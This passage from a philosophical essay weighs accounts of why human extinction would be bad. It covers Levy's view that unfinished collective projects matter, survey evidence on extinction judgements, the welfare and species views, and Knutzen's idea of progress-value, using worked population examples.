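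Comparing the two cases also helps show how much deaths and projects matter. In the painless asteroid case, everyone dies early and all human work stops. The childless ending removes the early deaths, while the heirs case keeps them but adds heirs who continue the work. We can ask which change is the greater improvement. Suppose one of these two endings had to happen 300 years from now, so that nobody alive today would be affected. The choice is then between a world in which billions of people lose half their lives and one in which nobody does but all human work ends.

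Many people would readily choose the childless ending. For them, the deaths are a larger part of what is bad about the painless asteroid than the loss of projects is. Someone who thinks the future could contain trillions of good lives might choose the heirs, provided the heirs' lives were good. Someone who agrees with Levy that lost projects account for "a great deal of the harm" might also choose the heirs, but only if "a great deal" means more harm than eight billion early deaths would cause. If it means less, Levy can choose the childless ending too.

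### Evidence from surveys

Schubert and colleagues based their survey on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Parfit had predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was bigger.

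For someone who counts only deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people accounts for most of the loss from extinction. In a world of eight billion, it would kill 6.4 billion people, and killing everyone would add 1.6 billion deaths. Most people answered as if they were counting this way. Researchers randomly divided a British sample of 1,251 into five groups, and in one of those groups 23 per cent thought that the step from 80 per cent to everyone was the greater one. The figure was 19 per cent in an American sample of 855 and 37 per cent in a smaller sample of Oxford students.

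The researchers suspected that people felt so strongly for the victims that they thought mainly about the immediate harm. They tested this by changing who the victims were and what happened to them. When the victims were sterilised instead of killed, the British figure doubled and the American one rose from 19 to 29 per cent, though the American rise narrowly missed statistical significance. So some people seem to notice a further loss in extinction when there are no deaths to think about.

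But 53 per cent of the British participants and 71 per cent of the Americans still thought the step from nobody to 80 per cent was greater, even though the catastrophe killed no one. They may have counted people left infertile as victims, since infertility seriously harms anyone who wants children. The childless ending differs mainly in that people choose not to have children, and the survey doesn't show how participants would have judged that.

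The version about zebras raises a problem for Levy. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, 44 per cent of the British participants and 35 per cent of the Americans thought the step to extinction was the greater one. Both figures are well above those for humans. Zebras have no science or cultural conversation, so these participants were not responding to the loss of a collective project. The researchers had chosen zebras because their extinction would probably have little effect on humans. The natural explanation is that people care about the species itself, and they might well care about *Homo sapiens* in the same way once they stop thinking about the victims.

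People may move away from counting deaths when they think harder. In both national samples, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how reflectively people answer questions, were more likely to think the step to extinction was greater. Schubert and colleagues call this finding suggestive and say it needs more research.

They also asked a separate sample of 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. Coleman and colleagues later found similar majorities when they asked about extinction within the next hundred years: 69 and 66 per cent in two American samples, and 70 per cent in a Chinese one. They did not repeat the comparison between killing 80 per cent of people and killing everyone, but most of their participants said they had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. Many of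 those who answered "bad" may therefore have been judging the catastrophe rather than the absence of humans afterwards.

### If a colleague finishes the book

Levy thought his cases also gave some support to the view that what matters in personal death is the stopping of an ongoing project, not death itself. We can test this view on a single death.

A historian dies at fifty, halfway through a book about the river trade in her home town. A colleague takes over her notes and finishes the book just as she would have done. Her death still seems very bad for her. If it was bad because it stopped her project, it should now be hardly bad at all. But she will never see her daughter grow up, or have another summer by the river. On the deprivation account, which Handfield accepts, these losses are what make her death bad, and the finished book makes up for very little of them.

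Levy could reply that the historian had many projects, and that the colleague has continued only one of them. Suppose, then, that a devoted aunt brings up her daughter, and a friend looks after her garden and runs the local history society. Others are now carrying on all her projects well, but she has still lost thirty years of life.

He could say instead that she wanted to do these things *herself*, so her projects ended with her. That may be true, but if a project ends whenever someone else takes it over, human science would also end when the aliens took it over, and he would have no basis for preferring the archive case.

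Humanity's case differs from the historian's in one important way. The book was only part of the historian's life, but humanity has no life of its own in the same sense. People enjoy summers by the river, but humanity does not enjoy them separately from those people. Once we have counted everything that extinction takes from each individual, humanity has much less left to lose, and a large part of that is shared activities such as science, law and music. A successor who continued those activities might therefore make up for most of the remaining loss, though the colleague could not do this for the historian.

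So Levy would do better to drop the claim about personal death. His lesson about individuals does not follow, because most of what makes an early death bad for the historian has no counterpart in the species. He can still hold that lost projects explain much of what is bad about a world without humans, even if they explain little of what is bad about dying at fifty.

But who loses when a collective project stops? Handfield suggests that an event can be bad for a species or a person only if that species or person would have fared better in some reasonably similar history without the event. To apply this, we would need to know what it means for humanity to fare well, as opposed to the people in it. Handfield thinks the greatest harm falls on the last generations. If people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, he says, this would threaten his projects much more than Plato's, which philosophers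 have already pursued for more than two thousand years.

On this account, the childless ending is bad for any of the last people who still wanted their work to go on. But if they had all accepted that it would stop, and had finished whatever could be finished, anyone who still thought the ending a great loss would need another explanation, perhaps the lives that nobody will live or the end of humanity itself.

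## Whether the loss is future lives or humanity itself

If the childless ending is bad, it must involve some loss besides the deaths. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) calls positions that accept this "further-loss views". Levy's view is one of them. Its main competitors are the welfare view, that the loss is the missing lives, and the species view, that the loss is humanity itself. Either competitor might explain why merging with the aliens seems so much better than extinction by the painless asteroid.

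### Parfit's three outcomes

Schubert and colleagues adapted their survey's comparison from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though the second war would kill only 80 million more people in a world of eight billion.

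His reason was how much history may still be to come. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If 80 million survivors rebuilt it, everything so far might be a tiny fraction of human history. In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp mentions an estimate by Greaves and William MacAskill, which they describe as conservative, that a quadrillion people could be still to come. On that figure, each of the last 80 million deaths would prevent 12.5 million later lives.

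Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Utilitarians would agree because extinction would destroy most of the happiness there could ever be. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts and moral progress. In the passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Parfit explains that extinction would be very bad for this group because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. So someone can accept his ranking of the three outcomes without holding the welfare view.

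The ideal-goods position sounds like Levy's, except that it doesn't matter who achieves the goods. If aliens who had never heard of us produced the greatest possible science and art, every good on the position's list would exist. On the project account, something would still be missing, because nobody would have continued what humans were doing.

### A loss that nobody suffers

Defenders of the welfare view have to explain how unlived lives can be a loss when the people who would have lived them never exist. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, denies that extinction harms these people. He adopts McMahan's explanation that causing a person to exist can benefit her even though she would not otherwise have been worse off. On this account, if her life would have been good, her absence is bad, though not bad *for her*.

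Da Silva concludes that extinction is bad only because of the welfare lost and any harm to people alive at the time. He then points out that other welfare could make up for the loss. Suppose a drug made everyone alive today far happier but also infertile. If it added more welfare than future generations would have enjoyed, extinction would be no loss overall. To match a quadrillion ordinary lives, the drug would have to give each of today's eight billion people the welfare of 125,000 extra lives. If the future were going to be short, a much smaller gain would be enough.

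The welfare view and the project account differ in this case. However happy the drug made the last generation, it would not finish their science. Someone who holds the project account could agree that the happiness was worth more than the science, but would still think that gaining it meant losing something of a different kind.

In Levy's cases, the welfare view favours the aliens, as long as the children of mixed couples and their descendants live good lives. It would also favour any other successors who lived good lives. Derek Shiller has even argued that we should make way for artificial successors if their lives would be much better than ours.

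### If adding happy people is neutral

Many people reject the first step of this reasoning. A couple who decide against having a child do not seem to make the world worse, even if the child would have been happy. According to the *neutrality intuition*, adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. On this view, we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to create happy people. If this is right, the absence of a quadrillion future lives is not a loss.

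It is hard to say what "neutral" means here, because it can't mean "equally good". Suppose the couple could have a child with a good life now or, if they wait until the mother has recovered from an illness, a different child with a better life. If having either child were exactly as good as having none, then having the first would be exactly as good as having the second. But having the second would be better, because that child would have a better life.

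It might mean, more loosely, that a world with the extra child is what Parfit calls *imprecisely equal* to a world without her. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) explains the idea with an example from Parfit. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater genius.

The philosopher John Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy slightly harms everyone alive and also leads to the birth of a million happy people. If the births are neutral, the policy should make things worse. But if we compare the two worlds only loosely, neither may be worse, and the births will have cancelled a real harm, which something neutral should not be able to do. Defenders of neutrality must either answer this objection or accept that new lives count for something.

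If neutrality is right and extra happy lives make nothing better, the lives of our part-alien descendants cannot explain why the interbreeding case is better than the painless asteroid. That would remove one rival to Levy's explanation. Levy also has reason to be sympathetic to neutrality, because he accepted that a thing is good only if it is good for someone, and it is natural to conclude that nobody misses out when a happy person never exists. But even if neutrality is right, the early deaths the asteroid causes might be enough to explain the difference.

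### Two populations of equal welfare

A cleaner test keeps the number of later lives the same. Suppose humanity dies out and one of two groups of successors takes its place. Each group would have a trillion people over its whole history. On a scale where zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, every life in both groups would score 50.

The *Keepers* grow up with human science. They know which questions we had answered, and they keep working on the rest. The *Strangers* know nothing about our science and have none of their own, but they live just as well, and they enjoy swimming and gossip as much as the Keepers enjoy astronomy.

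| | Lives | Welfare of each | Total | Continue our science? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers | 1 trillion | 50 | 50 trillion | Yes |
| Strangers | 1 trillion | 50 | 50 trillion | No |

The two futures are equally good on a total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, and on a view that ranks them by average welfare. Any pleasure the Keepers take in continuing old work is already included in their 50, so we can't count it again. On the project account, the Keepers' future is better, perhaps because it gives more meaning to what people did before.

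Changing the numbers shows how much better someone thinks the Keepers' future is. If each Stranger's life scored 51, the total view would favour the Strangers by a trillion. Someone who then preferred the Strangers would think that continuing our science was worth something, but less than a fiftieth of the Keepers' welfare. Someone who preferred the Keepers until the Strangers reached 75 would think it was worth half of that welfare. Levy's "some weight" fits the first person, and "a great deal of the harm" sounds more like the second.

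People could also prefer the Keepers because they think science is valuable, whoever does it. To test this, we can imagine the *Rediscoverers*, who never find our libraries but build up a science as good as the Keepers' from scratch. For someone who cares about ideal goods, the Rediscoverers are as good as the Keepers. I suspect many people would find the Keepers much closer in value to the Rediscoverers than to the Strangers. If so, much of the appeal of Levy's aliens comes from their having a rich culture at all, and only the rest comes from their continuing ours.

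The remaining loss may be larger for the arts. The Rediscoverers would eventually prove Pythagoras's theorem but would never write *The Magic Flute*, though they might write other operas as good. Someone who minds that cares about a particular valuable thing that already exists, not just about how much value of that kind there is. Some philosophers value humanity itself in this way.

### Humanity as something to keep

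Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. A person who truly appreciates a great cathedral will be disposed to see that it survives, and Frick thinks the right response to humanity's value includes a similar disposition.

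Finneron-Burns reports that Frick finds humanity's value in human capacities such as complex language, rational thought, responsiveness to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and thinks the reason to keep it going would lose its force if people's lives were not worth living.

One advantage of this view is that it fits the neutrality intuition, which holds that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Frick argues that we can cherish a thing, and want it to last, without wanting more of it. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived at once and then died out, or the same number lived one generation after another for millions of years.

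Finneron-Burns objects that humanity, unlike the Great Sphinx, cannot be preserved just by looking after what already exists, because humans die. If respecting the value of humans never requires us to create more of them, it allows extinction. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which we preserve by planting new trees. But the comparison seems to help Frick, because a forester can replace dying trees without wanting a bigger forest or a second one. The forester does need some idea of how few trees would still be a forest, and Finneron-Burns is right that it is equally hard to say how few people would still be humanity.

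Da Silva raises a different objection, that extinction can't be bad in itself because non-existence has no features of its own that could make it bad. Frick can answer that humanity itself has value, so its loss can be bad even if non-existence has no bad features. In the same way, the loss of a painting in a fire can be bad even if nothing is wrong with the empty wall.

Frick's view of the interbreeding case should depend on what has final value. If it is *Homo sapiens* as a biological species, the merger with the aliens destroys the species as surely as the asteroid does, so the species' final value cannot explain why the merger is better.

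The verdict changes if the value belongs to human capacities and the history that connects people. Frick imagines human generations that each start from scratch, unaware that any earlier generation existed. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Levy's mixed descendants could reason, make music and remember where they came from, so they might preserve more of humanity than Frick's isolated generations. Frick could then prefer the aliens for nearly the same reason as Levy. Frick and Levy would be more likely to disagree about the archive case, in which human work continues after humanity is gone.

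Finneron-Burns concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction, because her definition of humanity includes human bodies. Drawing on Williams, she suggests that bodies should matter because it may matter to *us* that our own kind does the thinking and singing, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. This leaves room for some loyalty to half-human grandchildren, but less and less as the human part disappears. Once no humans remained, her only reason to think the interbreeding case better than the painless asteroid would be that it involves no early deaths.

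### Clifton on rational activity

If we value human capacities, it might be simpler to say that extinction is bad because it would end rational activity. Owen Clifton examines this proposal in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, summarised by Queen's University. He begins with two objections to the utilitarian view. One is the slogan about making happy people. The other is that the view can't explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not, since a dystopia may contain more total happiness. For example, a utopia of ten billion people with lives at 80 has a total of 800 billion units of welfare, while a dystopia of a trillion people with lives at 1 has a trillion.

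Clifton had hoped that rational activity would do better, but he concludes that it faces similar objections in a more robust form. We have reason to help people become rational, but not to create more people because they would be rational. A teacher who helps a child think clearly has done something worthwhile, but it would be odd to have a child just so that there was more clear thinking in the world. The point about dystopia also seems to apply, since a vast prison full of engineers might do more reasoning than a small, happy country. Clifton ends by pointing his fellow critics of utilitarianism towards another alternative.

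The slogan is a weaker objection to the project account. Its defenders can agree that we have reason to help people finish what they have started, but no reason to create people so that there will be more unfinished work. They want successors for the sake of projects that already exist, just as a childless baker may want someone to take over her shop without thinking that the world needs more bakers. The prison is a harder case, because if its engineers were continuing human science, the project account would seem to imply that their future was good in some way, however badly they lived.

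### Weighing projects against welfare

Fanciullo turns this kind of worry into a general argument against "additional value views", on which humanity's future has some value beyond the welfare of the people in it. His targets include Frick's view and one closer to Levy's, from Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think that letting humanity end would wrong past people who made great sacrifices for future generations.

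He sets early deaths aside, as in the childless ending, and imagines futures with different mixtures of lives barely worth living and lives barely *not* worth living. A small version with 1,000 lives, each worth +1 or −1, illustrates the argument.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Compared with extinction, if humanity has additional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | Better |
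| 500 | 500 | 0 | Better, because of the additional value |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | ? |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | Worse |

It is hard to say what should replace the question mark. If the future with 499 good lives is no longer better than extinction, the additional value is too small to make up for a deficit of two units, and there seems little reason to introduce it. If that future is still better, the bad lives must outweigh the additional value at some later point. That point might be 400 good lives or 300, but Fanciullo thinks any choice would be arbitrary. Calling some of the mixtures imprecisely equal to extinction leaves a similar problem, because we would then have to say where they become definitely worse. He does not claim that this proves these views false, since there may be a right answer that we cannot find. But he thinks we should be suspicious of them, given that the welfare view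 gives a clear answer in every case.

The argument applies to the project account because Levy counts the end of collective projects as a harm in addition to suffering. He has no answer to how many barely bad lives would be worth having so that people could continue with mathematics.

However, the same argument would count against caring about almost anything besides welfare. A town council may think a medieval bridge is worth repairing for £1 million but not for £50 million, without being able to name the exact sum at which repair stops being worthwhile. We don't conclude from this that the bridge has no value of its own. Similar difficult weighing is hidden in the welfare view, because before we can give a life a score of +1 or −1, someone has to decide how much physical pain would outweigh the benefit of a happy marriage.

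Fanciullo's test also compares each future only with extinction. Both futures are better than extinction because the Keepers and the Strangers would all have lives well worth living, but we still have to choose between them. The value of continuing a project could decide that choice even if it could never justify a single bad life.

Fanciullo's later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), finds that the objection is a problem for "outright" value views but that many "conditional" views avoid it entirely, though they face a challenge of their own. A conditional version of the project account might hold that continuing a project has value only if the successors' lives are good overall. For example, it could add a tenth to the successors' total welfare if that total is positive, and nothing otherwise. The Keepers' future would then be worth 55 trillion and the Strangers' 50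 trillion, and making one life slightly worse would not suddenly remove a large amount of value.

The figure of a tenth is still a guess. The condition would also make great work worthless whenever the people who carried it on were miserable, which is hard to believe of the poems that prisoners composed in labour camps.

### If the future would be worse than nothing

Crisp doubts we can assume, as the discussion so far has, that most of the lives extinction would prevent would be good. He asks whether we should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth, and points out that survival would bring a huge amount of suffering, for animals as well as humans. To judge whether survival would be worth that suffering, he uses a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine going through all the experiences yourself. Crisp says he would decline if God offered him the chance to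 live through every pain and pleasure still to come.

Crisp's main argument concerns extreme agony. If you had to choose between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by a long period of happiness, you might think no amount of happiness could make up for the torture. Crisp considers this view reasonable, and adds that people who are not in agony probably underestimate how bad it is. If the view is correct, it would be best if the asteroid hit. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that the question deserves much more attention.

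People seem to weigh agony against ordinary pleasures. A family will drive to the seaside despite a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash. But if enough families go, someone will almost certainly die this way, and among a quadrillion people a great many would. Crisp could say that we accept the risk only because we think of our own trip and never of the total number of deaths.

On the Uehiro Centre blog, a reader called Roger put a milder form of the worry to Levy, suggesting that future suffering might outweigh anything good about our survival. Levy replied that, according to research on well-being, most people are fairly happy most of the time, though he was cautious about this evidence because he doubts how well people know their own minds. He also noted that even people who suffer badly tend to cling to life, though this may be only an evolved instinct. His reply helps if happiness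 can make up for suffering, but it does not answer Crisp's worry that no amount of happiness can balance an hour of torture.

David Benatar goes further, claiming in a passage Mogensen quotes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". His best-known argument is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who never exists therefore avoids all pain and loses nothing by going without pleasure. On this reasoning, it would have been better not to start even a very happy life if it included one bad headache.

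The neutrality intuition can seem to lead to the same conclusion. Most people who think adding a happy person is neutral also think adding a miserable one is bad. If we simply add up those judgements, a future with a million happy people for every miserable one looks worse than no future at all. Mogensen has argued that this does not follow, but anyone who relies on neutrality to set the welfare view aside needs a way to avoid it.

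For a pessimist, the later lives in the interbreeding case may be a reason to prefer the painless asteroid. But pessimism does not refute the project account, which concerns what is bad about extinction, not whether extinction would be bad on balance. Someone could think the end of humanity would be a mercy and still be sorry that nobody would finish the mathematics.

### Who else would choose the aliens

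Someone who would much rather humanity merged with the aliens than died painlessly in the asteroid strike could have any of several reasons. She might hold the deaths view or the welfare view. She might care about ideal goods and expect great science and art from a civilisation that can travel between stars. Or she might follow Frick in valuing humanity for its capacities and history, and think that most of what is precious about it would survive the merger.

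If she sets the early deaths aside and still prefers the aliens, she does not think that the end of *Homo sapiens* is all that matters, and she is probably not a pessimist like Benatar. But her preference cannot establish the project account, because someone who held any of these rival accounts would make the same choice. We would learn more by asking whether she prefers the Keepers to the Strangers, and whether she would still mind if the Rediscoverers came instead.

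## What projects humanity would leave unfinished

Someone who prefers the Keepers to the Rediscoverers thinks it matters that work humans have begun goes further, and not only that somebody does good science. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had a similar feeling long before Levy wrote his post. In *On maximizing happiness* (1978), Bennett counted only the welfare of people who actually exist or will exist. He thought it wrong to create someone who will be miserable, because an actual person will then suffer. But the happiness of merely possible people gave him no reason to create them, so he could not object to extinction on the ground that good lives would be missing.

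He still thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it was "an exciting story that involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He also mentioned a possible duty to finish "important business", but he regarded all this as a personal preference with no principle behind it.

That is a large concession. A reader of a serialised novel may badly want the next instalment without thinking that a friend who has lost interest is mistaken. If Bennett's wish is like that, we can learn from it what Bennett wants, but not whether extinction would be bad.

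Others have drawn much stronger conclusions from the idea. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Bruce Tonn (2009) derived the acceptable risk of extinction from three obligations, one of them an "Unfinished Business Criterion". All his answers were at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Anyone who wants a standard this strict needs to explain what the unfinished business is and why it matters.

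The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen (2023) makes the fullest attempt, in *Unfinished Business*, to find in Bennett's remark reasons that other people should also recognise. He calls the attempt exploratory, and he aims more to work out what the view could be than to defend it.

### Projects that can be finished

Knutzen begins by noting that most human progress is recent. Our ancestors took roughly a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, whereas people went from discovering cells to editing genes in about 250 years. Chimpanzees will probably live in 200 years much as they do now, but nobody can say that about humans. Knutzen claims only that humans are in the middle of something, perhaps near its start. He does not think progress is guaranteed, and he rejects older theories in which every society passes through the same stages, with Europe furthest along.

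A project can be left unfinished only if it has a goal. A *telic project* has a goal that people can reach or at least approach. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal he takes to be the systematic comprehension of nature. We can get closer to that goal even if nature is not fully comprehensible, or not to minds like ours. His example of a project without such a goal is art. Painters can finish individual paintings, but painting as a whole has no end point for them to work toward. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave at Lascaux that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

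These two kinds of project can have different kinds of value. When friends meet for dinner every Friday, each dinner is worth having, but none brings them closer to completing anything. Knutzen calls the value of keeping something going *perpetuation-value*. A woman who has translated half of the *Odyssey* has a reason to go on that the friends lack, because each further book she translates brings her closer to finishing. Knutzen calls the value of getting closer to completion *progress-value*, and he thinks it is what Bennett had noticed. The welfare view appeals to perpetuation-value, since good lives can follow one another without limit. So does much of Samuel Scheffler's account, on which extinction would destroy the things we are attached to.

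An unfinished project can contribute to the badness of extinction only if its goal is worth reaching. A man who has counted half the blades of grass on his lawn has no reason to count the rest. Knutzen makes the same point with a climber, who has reason to reach the summit only if getting there would be worthwhile on grounds other than having started the climb, for instance as an achievement.

Knutzen narrows the list again by separating moral from nonmoral goods. For him, nonmoral goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty make life worth living, while moral goods such as fairness and freedom from exploitation make life together decent. Feeding everyone may be more important than launching another space probe. But he thinks that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to keep humanity going, and that ending hunger could not, because nobody would be hungry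 if there were no people.

This seems right about hunger but less convincing about justice. People who worked out how to live together without anyone dominating anyone else would remove a wrong, but they would also achieve something difficult that nobody had managed before, as physicists would by unifying the forces of nature. Knutzen partly allows for this, since he says goals like perpetual peace mix moral and nonmoral elements.

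Knutzen's distinctions also make his view narrower than the one Parfit reported, on which the highest achievements in the sciences, the arts and moral progress still lie ahead. Of those three ideal goods, only science clearly has both a goal and the right kind of value. Art is excluded because it has no goal, but someone who accepts this can still believe that the greatest opera is unwritten. Extinction would prevent that opera, which is a loss on the view Parfit reported, but Knutzen's progress-value does not capture it.

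### The long relay race

If the goal of science is valuable in itself, it is not obvious why it matters who began the work. Knutzen insists that he wants endeavours already "up and running" to go further, not simply more achievements.

His relay race suggests a reason. In an ordinary relay, one runner crosses the line but the whole team wins. Knutzen imagines a race so long that it takes many lifetimes. The early runners die without learning the result, but their stages were as necessary as the last one, and if the team wins, they have won too. Collective achievement in science might work the same way. A clerk who wrote down the rainfall every morning in 1850 never heard of climate models, but if his figures help someone understand the climate two centuries later, he has a share in that achievement.

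Extinction is then like a race abandoned at the fortieth of a hundred legs. The early runners ran just as well, but their team does not finish. This would also explain a preference for the Keepers. The Rediscoverers might cover the same distance and even reach the same line, but they would be running a race of their own, and ours would still be unfinished. (This assumes that beings who are not human can take the baton at all.)

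However, Knutzen warns against relying too much on personal contribution. He writes that it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because our own small contribution had made a difference. People who never contributed anything can still want the work to succeed. He also doubts that we owe it to past people to make their sacrifices worthwhile, so he doesn't argue that stopping would let them down.

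After setting these two explanations aside, he has less to say about why the race should be ours. Someone who only wants the distance covered will be just as pleased with the Rediscoverers. A person might instead want her own team to cover it, even if she has never run herself, just as supporters who have never played a match are loyal to their clubs. But this kind of loyalty is close to the personal preference that Bennett confessed to. Not all loyalty is arbitrary. A woman has good reason to care more about the hospital her town has been building for ten years than about an equally good one planned elsewhere. A defender of the preference for the Keepers would have to show that caring about humanity's unfinished work is more like caring about the hospital than like supporting a club.

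### Progress without extra welfare

Parfit contrasted happiness with ideal goods, but the two are easy to confuse. Toby Ord looks forward to new dances, new kinds of thought and a deeper understanding of the world, and he also says that humans are unlikely to be anywhere near the best quality of life they could have. He might mean that cultural progress is good because it makes people better off. If that were the only reason it was good, the concern about unfinished projects would be part of the welfare view.

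Knutzen thinks progress also matters because it makes the future *meaningful*. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argues that a meaningful life is not the same as a happy or a moral one. For example, parents may hope that their daughter's life will have enough meaning without wanting it to have as much as possible, because she might have to give up too much else. Knutzen extends the idea from single lives to history. He imagines that in a million years culture reaches a point where humans have nothing significant left that they can do. People still have friends, make art and enjoy thinking about quantum physics, so many of their lives are meaningful, but history as a whole no longer progresses.

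He then supposes that scientific progress makes nobody better off, and asks whether it would still be meaningful if future people found a single theory of all the physical forces. He answers that it obviously would, and that he can tell this without knowing how well off those people are. The example doesn't fully separate the discovery's value from its benefit to people, because finding such a theory would presumably be a wonderful experience for somebody, and that is hard to ignore. But if we suppose that some unrelated misfortune cancels the benefit, the discovery still seems to count for something.

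Knutzen argues that welfare and meaning can also diverge. He describes a choice between a longer future in which culture achieves little and a shorter one in which it reaches its full potential, with the same average welfare in both. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and science consists of 100 great questions, of which humans have answered 20 so far. In the *Plateau*, humanity lasts a million years but soon stops making progress. In the *Climb*, it lasts 100,000 years and answers nearly all the questions.

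| | Plateau | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Lives | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Welfare of each life | 50 | 50 |
| Total welfare | 500 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Great questions answered | 25 | 90 |

On the total view, the Plateau is better than the Climb by 450 trillion units, and on the average view the two are equally good. Knutzen considers the Climb more meaningful. He argues that it could be rational to choose it, though not that we ought to, and that this would make no sense if meaning were the same thing as welfare.

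The Climb answers 65 more questions than the Plateau, but the Plateau has nine trillion extra lives. For someone who accepts the total view and adds a value for progress to prefer the Climb, each answer would have to be worth almost 7 trillion units, or the welfare of nearly 140 billion people. It is hard to believe that even learning whether we are alone in the universe is worth that much. Bennett would not have to value answers so highly, because he saw no reason to create happy people. If the Plateau's extra lives do not count in its favour, even a small value for progress could make the Climb better. How much unfinished projects matter in such a choice therefore depends heavily on whether the neutrality intuition is right.

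Knutzen also thinks that his view gives history an importance that the welfare view does not. On the welfare view, a universe with a single vast generation would be better than one with a trillion generations if it contained more total welfare. The philosopher Michal Masny, in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025), replies that progress could be compressed in the same way. Suppose that humanity completes science in either fifty years or five thousand, with billions of people doing the same total amount of work. In the shorter future, a hundred times as many people are at work at once. Masny sees no reason to think the shorter future would be less meaningful.

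Masny seems to be right that length in itself makes no difference here. Science takes a long time because each discovery has to wait for the ones it depends on, and a longer future is better for science only because it leaves room for more discoveries. Masny points out that if someone prefers progress to come in many small steps rather than one leap, a defender of the welfare view could equally prefer happy lives to be spread out. Knutzen can still say that his view is historical in another way, because, unlike the welfare view, it makes what remains to be done depend on what humans have already started.

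### A conversation with no finishing line

Levy's favourite image, by contrast, is a conversation, which has no goal that would complete it. In the Uehiro Centre post, he never suggests that ours is moving towards one. Knutzen and Levy agree that the painless asteroid would interrupt something valuable, but they would disagree about other endings.

They might rank the Plateau and the Climb in opposite orders. People on the Plateau still write songs and argue about politics, and each generation has something to add, even though it brings nobody closer to a goal. If the harm is that the conversation stops, the Climb is worse because it stops the conversation 900,000 years sooner. Similarly, one reader of Levy's post liked the image because it helps explain why being around for a shorter time might be worse. Levy could answer that people who have run out of discoveries are only repeating themselves,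 which is hardly a conversation. But the Plateau's musicians may still be writing new songs.

The two accounts also differ about a humanity that has finished its work. Suppose physicists prove the last theorem and everyone dies painlessly the next day. Knutzen has to say that humanity left no scientific work unfinished. Levy can still count the end of the conversation as a loss, just as old friends who have finally settled the question they always argued about would be sorry never to talk again.

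A project with a finishing line has one advantage, however, since it could be completed before the heat death of the universe, when no energy will be left for anything to happen. Levy concedes that heat death must end every conversation, so we have to find meaning somewhere other than in taking part in an indefinitely long one. The reader who liked his image replied that a great deal of conversation could take place first, and estimated that the matter in our part of the universe could support 10⁸⁰ or more computations. But the conversation will still end, and if its ending is what is bad, we can only postpone the harm.

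Knutzen's kind of value has a natural limit, so it need not face this problem. A team that won a race has still won it after the stadium is demolished. Similarly, if humans or their successors came to understand nature as fully as anyone can, the later heat death of the universe would not leave that project unfinished.

Progress-value fits physics but hardly applies to string quartets. The conversation picture fits string quartets but doesn't explain why it would be especially frustrating to die out just before learning whether there is life elsewhere. The project account is more plausible if it includes both. Extinction is then bad because it stops some activities worth continuing and cuts others off before they reach goals worth reaching.

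### Lights that nobody sees

If progress matters apart from welfare, it may seem to be valuable for nobody. Knutzen illustrates this worry with people standing in a line across a continent, each holding a light, so that together they make a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody will ever see it from there, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless. Perhaps the long history of human discovery is pointless for the same reason.

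He first answers that the objection begs the question, because insisting that an activity is pointless unless it adds to somebody's welfare just asserts the theory that his view denies. This is fair, but it would not persuade anyone who started with doubts. He also points to differences between science and the lights. Science is organised around something of real value, individual people find meaning in taking part, and others can understand and care about it.

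Science allows a stronger reply. The pattern of lights can exist without an observer, but comprehending nature requires someone who comprehends it, so whenever the project succeeds, someone is there to see it.

This reply works less well if the understanding is divided among very many people. Knutzen himself stresses that science depends on a huge division of labour. Suppose that in the year 5000 a million specialists have each mastered a tiny part of the final theory, and none of them can follow any other part. They may have completed the project in the sense that everything is written down somewhere, but it is much less clear that anyone understands nature. If this seems a disappointing end to science, then we want somebody to grasp how the parts fit together, as well as a complete record of the results.

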